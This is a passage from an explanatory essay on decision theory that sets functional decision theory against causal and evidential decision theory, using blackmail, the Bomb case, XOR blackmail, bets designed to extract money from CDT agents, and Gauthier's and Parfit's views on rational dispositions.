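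A CDT or EDT agent that knows in advance it will face the transparent boxes will want to bind itself to take only box B. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. The predictor responds to what the agent will do, whether or not the agent has bound itself. Binding often takes resources, and it is impossible when the agent doesn't foresee the problem. An FDT agent gets the same benefit by acting as it would have committed to act.

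A thought experiment from Yudkowsky's earlier work is meant to show that a CDT agent already sees the relevant difference between Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem. Before the prediction is made, the agent would eagerly accept a chance to bind itself to taking one box, because doing so improves its chance of getting the million. It would reject a similar offer to bind itself to not smoking, even before any cancer spreads, since that wouldn't help it avoid cancer. Yet when the time comes to act, CDT treats the problems alike, and the agent takes both boxes and smokes.

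Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a correct theory to endorse its own use. CDT fails this test because a CDT agent that could rewrite itself would do so to influence predictions that have not yet been made. An FDT agent that has received a blackmail letter would not want to switch to CDT, even briefly, because it concludes that a decision function that made such exceptions would attract more letters. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that CDT is inconsistent over time but deny that this is irrational.

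Soares makes this point in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an edited exchange with an anonymous correspondent. He again uses the example of a blackmailer with stolen source code, who this time demands $100 million and threatens $150 million in damage. The CDT agent can rewrite itself after the theft but before the attack, and it still ends up paying. A clever blackmailer could make the loss as large as she liked. But Soares concedes that CDT is internally consistent and that no argument could persuade a true CDT agent to use another theory for problems that began in its past, so the example can only persuade people who have not yet settled on a theory.

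The correspondent objected that FDT may be the best policy in advance, but someone who cares about their own life from now on should do whatever is best given what they now know. Acting later as if bound doesn't change what the predictor finds, the way a real commitment made earlier would have. Soares replied that anyone able to make such commitments should commit now to follow FDT in every problem that begins in the future. He says he has done so himself and has also made stronger commitments about problems that began in his past. He isn't worried that someone facing two full boxes might find the extra $1,000 too tempting, because the correct theory of choice, like the correct morality, might require more willpower than some people have.

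He compares one-boxing with keeping a New Year's resolution, where a person's future selves will reason much as the person does today. Yudkowsky and Soares put numbers on a similar case. An agent values getting fit at $1,000,000, which takes a few dozen visits to the gym, and values skipping a visit at $1,000. A CDT agent thinks that today's visit is neither necessary nor sufficient to make its future selves go, so it skips every time. An FDT agent treats this week's decision and next week's as the same decision, and goes. (A causal decision theorist could answer that going today helps to form a habit, which is an ordinary effect of going.)

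Their other argument is that EDT agents can expect to end up worse off by learning something, which economists commonly hold a rational agent should never do. Suppose that wearing a blindfold would turn the transparent-box problem back into the ordinary Newcomb's problem. A blindfolded EDT agent would take one box and expect $990,000. Without the blindfold, it takes both boxes and expects $11,000, so it would pay up to $979,000 not to look. An FDT agent expects $990,010 without a blindfold, so it would gain nothing by wearing one.

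This example doesn't count against CDT, since a CDT agent takes both boxes and expects $11,000 whether or not it can see inside them. A CDT agent can benefit from ignorance in other cases. For instance, if Stormy knows that Donald burns his mail unread, she has no reason to send him a demand. But she would be reacting to his ignorance, and game theorists already know that information can hurt a player when others know she has it. The economists' rule applies to an agent deciding alone, so it is a weak premise when predictors are involved.

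Yudkowsky and Soares don't put much independent weight on either argument. They say both get their force from the argument from utility, and that they would plausibly endorse self-binding or blindfolds too if those were important for getting more utility.

### Scoring a policy before the first observation

Much therefore depends on how one measures "more utility", and Yudkowsky and Soares are not precise about it. MacAskill collects passages in which they seem to mean the average over repeated encounters with a dilemma, the expectation from some unstated moment, or the utility the agent would get in possible worlds other than its own. He thinks they most often mean utility over a lifetime. Yudkowsky and Soares admit in their conclusion that they do not yet know, on a formal level, "what optimality consists in".

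Abram Demski, a researcher who defends FDT, offered a more exact standard in comments on MacAskill's post. Under this standard, anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a "construction", a well-specified way of putting agents into it. The construction determines how probable each situation was before the agent observed anything, and policies should be scored using those probabilities.

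A CDT agent that receives a letter demanding $1,000 and threatening $1,000,000 of damage needs no more information to decide, and it pays. By Demski's standard, the problem is incomplete until we know whether the sender chooses her victims by predicting their responses or writes to everybody, even though the letter could be identical in both cases.

Demski regards UDT as the clearest illustration of the standard, in what game theorists call single-player extensive-form games. Such a game is a tree. At some branching points chance decides, with known probabilities, and at others the player does. The player may be unable to tell some of its decision points apart, in which case its policy has to treat them in the same way. Every path ends in an outcome z with a utility U(z), and the value of a policy π is

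V(π) = Σ P(z | π) · U(z)

A UDT agent follows the policy with the highest V. Its optimality here follows almost immediately, because any other theory's recommendations also amount to a policy in the same tree, and the UDT agent has already chosen the best one. It gives up subgame optimality, the requirement that the rest of the plan be best from every point the player reaches. Demski identifies that requirement with CDT's advice.

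Blackmail fits into such a tree if the blackmailer's forecast counts as one of the victim's moves. The blackmailer works out how the victim would answer a demand, so the modelled victim answers at one point in the tree and the real victim answers at a later one. The player has the same information at both points and must give the same answer. V then ranks the two policies by the same average losses that the engineer compares, so a UDT agent refuses if the blackmailer is accurate enough for the stakes. A causal decision theorist could accept the arithmetic but object to the tree, because the blackmailer makes the forecast, and drawing it as the victim's own move already grants much of what FDT needs.

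MacAskill doubts that anyone should ever use old probabilities to make a choice. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus sandwiches, but you have since tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. Avocado has the higher expected utility by your earlier probabilities, but you should obviously choose hummus.

Demski answers that the objection is mistaken about what to score. We should score policies, which specify what to do in each state of information, and discovering that you like hummus is a different state from discovering that you like avocado. Suppose you originally gave avocado a 70% chance of being your favourite, and your favourite is worth 1 and the other sandwich 0. By those original probabilities, "Always take avocado" scores 0.7 and "Take whichever I turn out to like" scores 1. The second policy tells you to eat hummus if you discover that you like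 it.

One can see from this when UDT agrees with ordinary updating. If neither the chance of an observation x nor the payoff after it depends on what the agent would do on seeing something else, and the agent's policy doesn't affect the chance of x either, the value of a policy splits into separate terms:

V(π) = Σ P(x) · E[U | x, π(x)]

If the agent's policy π doesn't affect P(x), the probability that x occurs, then the best response to x is whatever is best given x. This is true in the sandwich case, where nobody is predicting anything. But if a predictor responds to the policy, P(x) depends on π. Changing the response to x then changes how often x occurs, so the agent can't choose its response as if x were certain.

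Demski compares the complaint that FDT does badly in MacAskill's Bomb, where an unlucky agent burns to death, with a gambler's complaint about losing a bet that had excellent odds. The comparison isn't quite fair to the critics, since the gambler has already lost, whereas a blackmail victim can still limit the damage by paying. Another commenter, who works at MIRI, gives an example in which the loser of a bet still has a choice. A good predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin at two to one. If you call it correctly, she gives you $2, but only if she predicted that you would pay your $1 on losing. If you call it wrongly, you can walk away without paying. With a perfect predictor, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 per bet, which you give up if your policy is to walk away. But once you have lost, paying gains you nothing, so anyone who would still pay has accepted that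 an act can be rational because of what it would have earned had the coin landed the other way.

Demski's standard applies to one player who knows the probabilities and has no uncertainty about logic or mathematics, and Demski says it leaves other cases open. A causal decision theorist doesn't have to adopt it, because CDT is optimal by its own standard. Demski denies that this makes the theories equally good. If agents could choose a procedure for later problems, CDT and EDT agents would often choose FDT by their own standards, and FDT agents would choose it too. This argument rests on the view that the best procedure should follow the best policy and the best policy should take the best acts. MacAskill assesses agents and acts separately, and so sees no need for the two verdicts to match.

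### Whether the threatened agent can take the threat as given

Schwarz argues that the demands refusers avoid are irrelevant to someone who is already being blackmailed. For that person, he writes, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." Soares rejects this, arguing that an agent should not treat its situation as settled while it is still deciding.

He starts by observing that a deterministic program will produce only one output. To choose, it has to consider outputs it will never give, so every deterministic agent reasons about scenarios that cannot occur. On this view, the purpose of a decision procedure is to make bad outcomes impossible, or at least very unlikely.

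In the MIRI exchange, Soares illustrates this with a case where CDT does well. An agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it otherwise would, and it then needs a check-up that costs $1,000. As the problem is described, the agent also knows that it takes the $100 only when a ray has hit it. An EDT agent takes the $1, because taking the $100 would be evidence that it needs the check-up, and the description remains true. A CDT agent takes the $100, which makes the description false. Soares counts this as a merit of CDT, and few causal decision theorists would disagree.

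A stranger example is XOR blackmail. An agent has heard a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true. She sends the agent a letter if and only if either the house is sound and the agent will pay her $1,000 on reading the letter, or the house has termites and the agent will not pay. If she never errs, a payer receives the letter only when the house is sound, and a refuser only when it has termites. If the probability of termites is t, a refuser loses t × $1,000,000 on average, and a payer loses that plus (1 − t) × $1,000. EDT agents pay because paying is evidence that the house is sound, while CDT and FDT agents refuse.

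In Soares's account, the FDT agent considers how the predictor makes her forecast, rather than reasoning, "I have the letter, so I must be in one of the worlds where letters arrive." The predictor has to imagine the agent in a sound house with the letter in hand. If the agent would refuse there, that combination never occurs, which Soares summarizes as "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". A person reading the letter should therefore allow that their own refusal may rule out the scenario.

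The same reasoning applies to Stormy. If her forecasts are perfect, she has to imagine Donald reading her demand before she sends it. If he would refuse, she doesn't send it, so he reads it only in her imagination. In May 2020 a reader of Schwarz's blog quoted a similar argument by a LessWrong user called dxu. Dxu wrote that Schwarz assumes the person under threat is real, though nothing in the story establishes this, and that the person's own decision whether to pay determines whether they are real or imagined.

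Schwarz replied that he is sure he is the real version of himself, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He could see what dxu probably meant but found no argument that it matters to rational choice. An earlier commenter had objected that the situations where FDT agents do worse are logically impossible, and Schwarz answered that they are possible because the predictors in his examples are fallible. Some agents who refuse demands still receive them, and refusing doesn't make those demands unreal. For these cases, a defender of FDT has to argue that refusing is worthwhile on average because such errors are rare.

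The cosmic ray case also differs from the blackmail case in a way that supports Schwarz's position. The CDT agent falsifies a claim about its own choice, which was still open, while the FDT agent would have to falsify a claim about a letter that has already arrived.

Doubt about being real makes more sense if the blackmailer forecasts by running a conscious simulation of her victim, as in Neal's treatment of Newcomb's problem. Even then, the doubt may not favour refusing. A comment on MacAskill's post considers an agent who might be a simulation and who cares only about itself. Its answer makes no difference to it if it is simulated, because it will cease to exist as soon as it has answered, but the harm is real if it is real. A purely selfish victim should therefore act as though it were real, and pay. Refusing makes sense only if the simulated victim cares what happens to the original.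 UDT agents are designed to care, because their utilities are defined over whole histories of the world, with no marker for which person in them is "me". The commenter sees no problem with this in a machine, since its designers have no reason to make it selfish, but thinks that human values plausibly include this kind of selfishness.

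## The case for judging each decision as it stands

For a causal decision theorist, how an agent came to face a choice matters only as evidence about what each option would now cause. Once Donald has received Stormy's demand, he can pay the hush money or take the larger loss, and neither act will change whether she wrote to him. In a comment from May 2020, Schwarz says that how a person got into a situation usually has no bearing on what they should do in it.

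He therefore prefers a test that compares theories across many decision problems, regardless of how those problems arose. Suppose a CDT agent and an FDT agent each receive a hundred letters like the one in Mechanical Blackmail. The CDT agent pays every time and loses $100,000 in total, while the FDT agent refuses every time and loses $100 million. In the engineer's regrouped formula, giving both agents the same problems sets the second sum to zero, so only their performance within each problem counts.

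A defender of FDT can object to how the letters are distributed in this test. If both agents get a hundred letters whatever they would do, the sender is effectively indiscriminate, and an FDT agent who knew this would pay too. The theories recommend different actions only if the agent has good reason to think the sender chose her victims by prediction, and then a refuser should receive far fewer than a hundred letters. The test therefore has to consist of the rare cases in which a good predictor made a mistake. Schwarz can accept that description, since the person in such a case still has to choose. He admits that neither side can prove from neutral premises whether refusing to pay $1 is insane.

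### Guaranteed Payoffs and Bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill starts from a principle meant to be one that nearly everyone would grant, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain what state the world is in and how much utility each option would yield, it should take the option that yields the most. Expected utility averages over what the agent doesn't know, so the agent shouldn't need a theory of it in these cases. MacAskill argues that FDT violates even this principle, using a case called Bomb.

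An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free but contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to predict which box it would take, and put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted Right. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right and put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and knows that nobody will ever predict its actions again.

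CDT and EDT agents take Right and pay the $100, while an FDT agent takes Left. The FDT agent chooses what its decision function returns on seeing the bomb and the note. If the output is "Left", the simulation almost certainly took Left too, so there would be no bomb. Let D be the loss from burning to death, in dollars. An agent disposed to take Left loses D/10²⁴ on average, while one disposed to take Right loses almost exactly $100. Left is therefore the better policy unless D is more than about $10²⁶. This calculation has the same form as the one for blackmail, with the $100 in place of the hush money.

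The agent in Bomb is already looking at the bomb when it chooses. This makes its choice different from driving across town to save $100, where the driver accepts a much greater risk of death than one in 10²⁴ but does so before any crash has happened. MacAskill thinks FDT's advice to take the box with the bomb is much more implausible than even the worst advice CDT or EDT gives.

He anticipates the objection that a good reasoner is never completely certain of an empirical fact. He replies that an agent may be certain of whatever counts as its evidence, and that one could write a very similar principle for agents who are almost certain. A commenter also objected that someone who sees the bomb is more likely to have been misinformed about the predictor than to be seeing one of its extremely rare errors. This doubt affects FDT's verdict too. Suppose the agent initially gave a one-in-a-million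 chance that the predictor errs 1% of the time. Someone disposed to take Left then had about one chance in 100 million of meeting a bomb, so Left is the better policy only if D is below about $10 billion. With realistic doubts about the predictor, FDT still recommends Left, but only at much lower stakes.

Demski's main reply is again that the loss falls in an almost impossible branch. He also thinks Bomb shows that the two sides mean different things by "decision problem". Suppose we delete the predictor and say only that Left kills the agent and Right costs $100. A CDT or EDT agent treats this as the same problem, but an FDT agent treats it as a completely different one and takes Right.

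Demski says that a version of FDT could accept Guaranteed Payoffs if the principle required certainty before the problem began. Bomb would not meet that condition, because the predictor's error rate is a source of uncertainty. If she never erred, an agent disposed to take Left could not be in the situation. MacAskill applies the principle to what the agent knows when it chooses. Each version follows almost directly from its holder's view of rational choice, so the principle gives an undecided reader little reason to prefer one view to the other, and intuitions about the case matter more.

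### What the simulation saw

MacAskill does not specify what the simulated agent saw before it chose. A commenter on his post points out that this detail changes what UDT recommends, and presumably what FDT recommends as well.

Suppose the simulated agent sees no bomb in Left. It would take Left, as anyone would, and the predictor would almost always leave that box empty. The real agent's response to seeing a bomb doesn't affect the forecast, because the predictor never examined that response. If there is a bomb, the predictor has made one of her very rare mistakes, and UDT recommends taking Right, so the theories agree in this case.

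They disagree only if the simulation also saw a bomb. In that case, an agent who sees a bomb can't tell whether it is real or the simulation. The commenter thinks a purely selfish person should still take Right, for the same reason that a purely selfish blackmail victim should pay.

Another commenter answered that even this selfish person, before opening their eyes, would want to commit to taking Left, and that the intuition in favour of Right just reflects a failure to make a useful commitment in time. The first commenter agreed that the person would want to commit, but imagined them replying that they hadn't done so, and that taking Right was therefore now rational. He didn't know how to answer this without showing that such selfishness is itself a mistake. The other commenter conceded that taking Right would be rational for that person.

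FDT's defenders also argue more generally that a good policy can turn out badly in some cases. Causal decision theorists accept this. They would approve if the agent had chained itself to Left before the prediction, and it would then have had nothing to decide when the bomb appeared. But the agent in Bomb isn't chained, so FDT's defenders have to show that a policy it would have been wise to fix in advance still gives it a reason to act when nothing holds it to that policy.

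### The sleeper who must cut off a leg

In June 2026, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog restated the case against FDT in *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*. The post argues that FDT is too indeterminate to give advice, repeats the Bomb thought experiment, and adds a case in which the FDT agent's loss isn't rare.

Everyone falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates you to find out whether, thirty years after waking, you would painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. She wakes you only if she predicts that you would, and her predictions are 99.9% accurate. Waking up is very good for you. If she wakes you, should you cut off your leg thirty years later?

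According to Bentham's Bulldog, FDT implies that you should cut off your leg, which seems crazy when you have been awake for three decades. Let W be the value of waking and L the harm of losing the leg. Someone disposed to cut gets 0.999 × (W − L) on average, and someone who isn't gets 0.001 × W, so cutting is still the better policy as long as L is less than about 99.9% of W.

Nearly all followers of FDT wake up and lose a leg here, whereas in Bomb they almost never burn, so a defender can't dismiss the loss as a rare event. Parfit's hitchhiker is a better comparison, because he also receives a large benefit first and takes a loss later, when taking it can no longer affect whether he gets the benefit. Anyone who thinks a selfish hitchhiker should pay the driver needs to explain why the sleeper shouldn't cut off the leg. Gratitude and promises explain part of the difference in our reactions,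 but a defender of FDT can't rely on either when the hitchhiker is selfish.

Defenders of functional decision theory have often told Bentham's Bulldog that the person choosing might be the predictor's simulation. Bentham's Bulldog replies that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, and the person choosing knows that they are. This stipulation doesn't obviously help. An accurate simulation will also conclude that it is conscious and reason from there, so reaching that conclusion doesn't distinguish the person from the simulation. If the simulation reasons differently at this step, it may predict the person badly. Bentham's Bulldog has a better reply, which is that a self-interested simulation would have no reason to care what happened to the original, but this applies only to selfish agents.

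Bentham's Bulldog says that decision theories are about which decisions are sensible, and that how to program an AI is a separate question. A defender of FDT can accept this definition and still deny that it settles the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether the policy an act belongs to can make the act sensible.

### Standards for acts and procedures for choosing them

MacAskill makes the same complaint using a distinction from moral philosophy. A criterion of rightness is an account of what makes an act right, while a decision procedure is a method for choosing acts. Checkmate determines who wins at chess, but a player who thought only about checkmate would play worse than one who followed rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, a utilitarian may do more good by following simple rules about honesty and kindness than by calculating the consequences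 of every act. Someone who had never heard of utilitarianism could, in principle, always do what is right by utilitarian standards.

CDT and EDT are criteria of rightness for acts, and neither implies that people should constantly calculate expected utilities. As MacAskill reads Yudkowsky and Soares, they mostly look for the procedure that would earn an agent the most over its life, and then count an act as right if it conforms to that procedure. He compares this with rule consequentialism, which judges sets of rules by their consequences and acts by whether they follow the best set. He concludes that FDT is "not playing the same game" as CDT or EDT, and finds it odd that a whole paper treats them as rivals.

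If FDT were only a procedure, Donald could accept both theories, agreeing that an FDT agent attracts fewer demands and that paying this one is right. But Yudkowsky and Soares also say that refusing is the rational act, so the theories conflict about what Donald should do. Given MacAskill's distinction, FDT's success as a procedure, even if we grant it, doesn't establish that refusing is rational.

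FDT faces a familiar objection to rule consequentialism. If rules matter because of their consequences, why follow one when breaking it would do more good? A defender of FDT can reply that exceptions have bad consequences when someone is predicting them. If you refuse blackmail except when the blackmailer has misjudged you, she can expect you to pay, because every victim who receives a demand could claim the exception. That gives an engineer a reason to leave the exception out, but it doesn't explain why someone who already has the demand, and can still pay, should refuse.

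Demski replies that one can apply MacAskill's own method more narrowly, to an algorithm's output on a particular input. Even by causal standards, "Left" is the algorithm's best output in Bomb, since changing the output would also change what the predictor's copy does. MacAskill could agree about the output and still say the act of taking Left is wrong, since he judges acts separately.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

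This dispute is much older than FDT. One-boxers used to taunt two-boxers by asking why they weren't rich if they were so smart. Allan Gibbard and William Harper answered in 1978 that a good predictor who rewards irrational choices will make irrational people rich. Lewis agrees in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), writing that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million because "the riches were reserved for the irrational".

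Lewis asked whether one-boxers should at least concede that a predictor could reward irrationality, whatever rationality turns out to be. He tried to construct a mirror image of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor leaves a million only for people she expects to choose irrationally by the evidential standard. The story contradicts itself whatever that standard recommends. If it favours two boxes, the predictor leaves the million for one-boxers, which makes taking one box excellent evidence of a million, so the standard favours one box after all. If it favours one box, she rewards two-boxers, and by the same reasoning the standard favours two. If the options are tied, she leaves no million for anyone, and taking both boxes is better by $1,000, so they aren't tied.

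The evidential theorist can therefore consistently deny that irrationality was rewarded in Newcomb's problem, and Lewis regretfully calls the result a standoff. A similar argument seems to work for FDT when the predictor computes the agent's decision function, because a large enough reward for an output makes FDT recommend that output. In *Richness and rationality*, Bales (2018) also concludes that the argument from riches ends in deadlock, and argues that a newer variant by Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden does not resolve it.

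Wells develops the causal theorist's answer in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*. Suppose an observer puts $1 million in the opaque box for people with blue eyes, and that blue-eyed people take one box while others take both. The blue-eyed people get rich, but nobody would credit their wealth to their choices, which cost each of them $1,000. Wells says the same of Newcomb's problem. If the predictor uses a brain scan, people with the right kind of brain find $1 million in the box, and the others never had the chance to win it.

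Schwarz applies the same defence to blackmail, remarking that the agent doesn't have the option of not being blackmailed. The payer has worse opportunities than the refuser but makes the better choice given those opportunities. Wells discusses an agent rather like an FDT agent, who may look into the opaque box and takes only that box whatever it contains. Wells calls this behaviour insane, even though the agent ends up rich, and attributes the riches to better opportunities. (In Drescher's version, though, an FDT agent would take both boxes if it found the opaque one empty.) The analogy with eye colour is weaker if the predictor runs the agent's decision function, because eye colour doesn't depend on how anyone decides. This makes no difference to the causal theorist, since the agent can't now change the forecast in either case.

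Wells also offers a case meant to leave evidential agents poorer even when everyone has equal opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, with no added benefit. After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts which the agent will do. She turns a light on if the box holds the cheque and she expects the agent to take it for free. She turns it off if the box holds the invoice and she expects the agent to pay. In the other two cases, she tosses another coin to set the light. The agent can look at the light before deciding, or give up $2,000 to decide without looking.

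Suppose the predictor never errs. If the light is on, an agent that pays $3,000 for the box can be certain that it contains the cheque, for a gain of $3,000. An agent that takes the box for free has a one-third chance of getting the invoice and an expected gain of only $2,667. If the light is off, paying gives an expected loss of $3,667, while taking the box for free gives a certain loss of $4,000. An EDT agent that saw the light would therefore pay either way, losing $2,000 on average. Because it foresees this, it pays $2,000 not to look and then takes the box for free, for an average loss of $1,000. A CDT agent looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

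The example doesn't give the causal theorist an argument against FDT. The coin determines what is in the box, so the best policy is to take it for free whatever the light does. An FDT agent that selects whole policies would therefore do the same as the CDT agent. Even the argument against EDT is disputed. Arif Ahmed argues in his reply, *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere*, that Wells has not described a problem in which the claim is true. He identifies four problems the example could represent and finds that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in all of them.

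In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) attacks the appeal to opportunities more directly. Harry Frankfurt described a case in which Black wants Jones to do something and will intervene only if Jones is about to do otherwise. Jones does it of his own accord, so Black never intervenes. Many philosophers accept that Jones still had no opportunity to do anything else.

In Ahmed's version, Jones can press one of two buttons, O or M. O pays him $1,000 and M pays nothing. If a chip in Jones's brain detects a pattern that always precedes a choice of M, Black rewires the machine so that either button pays an extra million. Jones presses O and gets $1,000. Since the rewiring comes before the choice, this is a Newcomb problem, and pressing M corresponds to taking one box. But Black has made sure that Jones can't press M without getting a million. So if Jones could have pressed M,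 it seems he could have had the million, and he can't complain that he lacked the opportunity.

Ahmed claims only that one can't accept both this reading of Frankfurt's cases and the appeal to opportunities. A causal theorist can keep the appeal by saying that Frankfurt's Jones did have another opportunity. The argument also does little to support refusing blackmail, because Donald knows that the demand has arrived, whereas Jones doesn't know whether the chip has found the pattern.

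Bentham's Bulldog uses against FDT the argument that the right theory is the one whose followers do better. In the smoking lesion problem, people who follow EDT smoke less and are healthier on average, yet defenders of FDT don't conclude that EDT is right. They can answer with the comparison Sjölander proposes, which considers what would happen if everyone were taught EDT. This would remove no lesions and would only deprive people of a harmless pleasure. But this answer requires a judgement about which correlations matter, so the average outcome among existing followers can't decide between the theories.

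### Bets on which a CDT agent loses money

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) object to CDT without relying on lifetime scores. Their agent faces a single choice and makes a losing purchase even though it could decline at no cost.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take. Both believe her prediction has a 75% chance of being right. Whichever box the buyer takes therefore has a 25% chance of containing $3. Its expected value is $0.75, so the buyer loses $0.25 on average.

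A CDT buyer starts with its beliefs about yesterday's prediction, before taking its own choice into account. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the seller predicted it would take neither box, box 1 or box 2. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These probabilities sum to 1 + p₀, so at least one is 0.5 or more. The CDT buyer expects that box to be worth at least $1.50, so it expects to gain at least $0.50 by buying it, and does. Once it has paid, it believes, as the seller does, that the box is probably empty.

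The seller only needs to predict slightly better than chance. If she is right 60% of the time, she can put any amount between $2 and $2.50 in the boxes and still profit from a CDT buyer.

A causal theorist could object that the expected loss is calculated the evidential way, which is the point in dispute. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore extend the case so that the loss is certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The CDT buyer can't bind itself to decline the boxes. It treats Tuesday's choice like any other future event, predicts that it will buy a box, and expects to lose $0.25. It pays the $0.20, although it could have kept all its money by declining both offers.

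People are fairly predictable even in rock-paper-scissors, where they have reason not to be, and anyone with the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly. This weakens the reply that nobody could predict a CDT agent well enough. The buyer could gain $0.50 on average by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict, but CDT never strictly prefers tossing it, so some CDT agents won't. If the seller can see the toss and empty the boxes in response, tossing the coin causes a loss, so the CDT buyer avoids it and buys a box as before.

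Causal theorists could also accept the inconsistency between Monday and Tuesday. In Newcomb's problem, they can explain why an agent would commit to taking one box before the prediction but take two boxes afterwards, because the agent can no longer influence the contents once the prediction is made. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that no such event separates Monday from Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction before both. The CDT agent just treats its present choice differently from its future one. A causal theorist might also dismiss cases like this as irrelevant, though a very similar problem first set CDT apart from other decision theories.

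Amending CDT is more promising. One proposal permits only choices that still look best once the agent knows it will make them, but no choice here meets this condition unless the agent has an unpredictable coin. For example, after deciding on box 1, the buyer would prefer box 2. Another proposal has the agent follow the policy it would have chosen before its first decision. This avoids the $0.20 loss but not the loss in the single sale. Oddly, it also means that an agent in Newcomb's problem would take one box if it had decided whether to eat a peppermint before the predictor's examination, but two if it had made no earlier decision.

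A third amendment gives the buyer several probability distributions instead of one, and has it judge each option by the distribution on which that option does worst. Box 1 is probably empty on one distribution and box 2 on another, so the buyer declines both. This agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so pays $1,000 more on every distribution. In Donald's position, it would also still pay the hush money, because exposure would be worse on every distribution.

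Oesterheld and Conitzer call the single sale a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT, and they think causal theorists must change their theory at least this much. Those who abandon CDT don't have to adopt FDT. EDT also declines both boxes, and an EDT agent who had received Stormy's demand would pay it.

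## Judging acts by CDT but choosing the agent's commitments or values

A causal decision theorist can agree with the engineer that Donald would do better over his life as a refuser, and still hold that he should pay once he receives Stormy's demand. Of the several philosophers who defend such views, some accept that a well-built Donald would act irrationally when he refused. Others would have him commit himself to refusing beforehand, so that he has no decision left to make, or would give him values that make refusing the better act by CDT's standard.

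### Global CDT

MacAskill sketches one such view at the end of *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Decision theorists mostly assess acts, but a person's character, motives and rules have effects too, so one can ask whether a different character or rule would have had better ones. MacAskill proposes that the right character, like the right act, is the one with the highest expected utility. Global CDT is the version of this proposal that calculates expected utility causally.

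MacAskill's main example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players can cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. He also assumes that the other player would use the money poorly, which removes an altruist's reason to cooperate. According to global CDT, defecting is the right act. But the right sort of person to be may be one who cooperates, for instance if past cooperation brings new opportunities or if other people can tell what sort of person you are.

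He says the same of blackmail. With the earlier losses of 1 for paying and 9 for exposure, and a blackmailer who is right 95% of the time, Donald should be a refuser. But if a demand arrives anyway, the right act is to pay and lose 1 rather than 9, so a Donald with the right character would do the wrong thing. MacAskill sees no paradox in this. He objects to calling it "rational irrationality", because the disposition is rational and the act is irrational, so no single thing is both.

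The two verdicts differ partly because they cover different stretches of time. Donald's disposition gets credit for demands it prevented before he had to act. If we instead evaluate dispositions from the moment he reads Stormy's letter, a disposition to refuse can only hurt him, because he will never be in a similar position again. Global CDT would then have him lose it if he could. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* suggests that acts and ways of deliberating won't receive conflicting verdicts if we evaluate both as wholes or both through time. MacAskill could answer that he already treats them alike, since he counts the effects of each from when it begins, and a character begins long before most of the acts it produces.

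### Parfit and Gauthier on rational dispositions

The phrase MacAskill objects to comes from Parfit, who discussed a case of Thomas Schelling's in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him very irrational. He then begs the robber to go ahead. The robber sees that threats no longer work on him, so he has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Parfit concludes that taking the drug was rational but that what the man does under its influence is still irrational.

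David Gauthier took the opposite view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He held that a disposition to choose is rational if no alternative disposition would give the agent more expected utility, and that a choice is rational if it expresses a rational disposition. On this view, Donald is right to refuse if he is right to be a refuser. Yudkowsky and Soares's view is similar, and one of Schwarz's complaints as a referee was that they mentioned neither Gauthier nor Justin Fisher, whose disposition-based decision theory is also similar.

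Parfit and Gauthier disagree about whether the benefits of a disposition support the acts it produces. Parfit's side can draw an analogy with beliefs. If someone offers you a fortune to believe that two and two make five, it may be worth finding a hypnotist, but the belief will still be false. Gauthier's side can reply that a belief has to fit the facts, whereas a choice only has to serve the agent's aims, and a refuser's aims are better served over his life. Gauthier's side can also say that the drugged man isn't really choosing, since he has lost the ability to deliberate. A lucid refuser is harder for Gauthier to explain, because a lucid person facing the demand can see that paying would serve every aim he has from now on.

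In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier narrowed his claim. He now held that carrying out a plan is rational only if the agent still expects, when the time comes, to do better by carrying it out than if he had never adopted it. Paying in Parfit's hitchhiker passes this test, because someone who pays $1,000 in the city is far better off than if he had been left in the desert. Refusing blackmail after the demand has arrived fails it, because the victim loses 9 by refusing and would have lost at most 1 had he never become a refuser. In Bomb, an agent following this test takes Right and pays the $100.

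Many people react to these cases in this way, so the revised test has some appeal. (It does tell the sleeper to cut off his leg, provided waking up is worth more to him than the leg.) But it removes the deterrence that made refusing valuable. A blackmailer who knows that her victim follows Gauthier's test can predict that he will pay once she has made the demand, even if he plans to refuse.

### Binding

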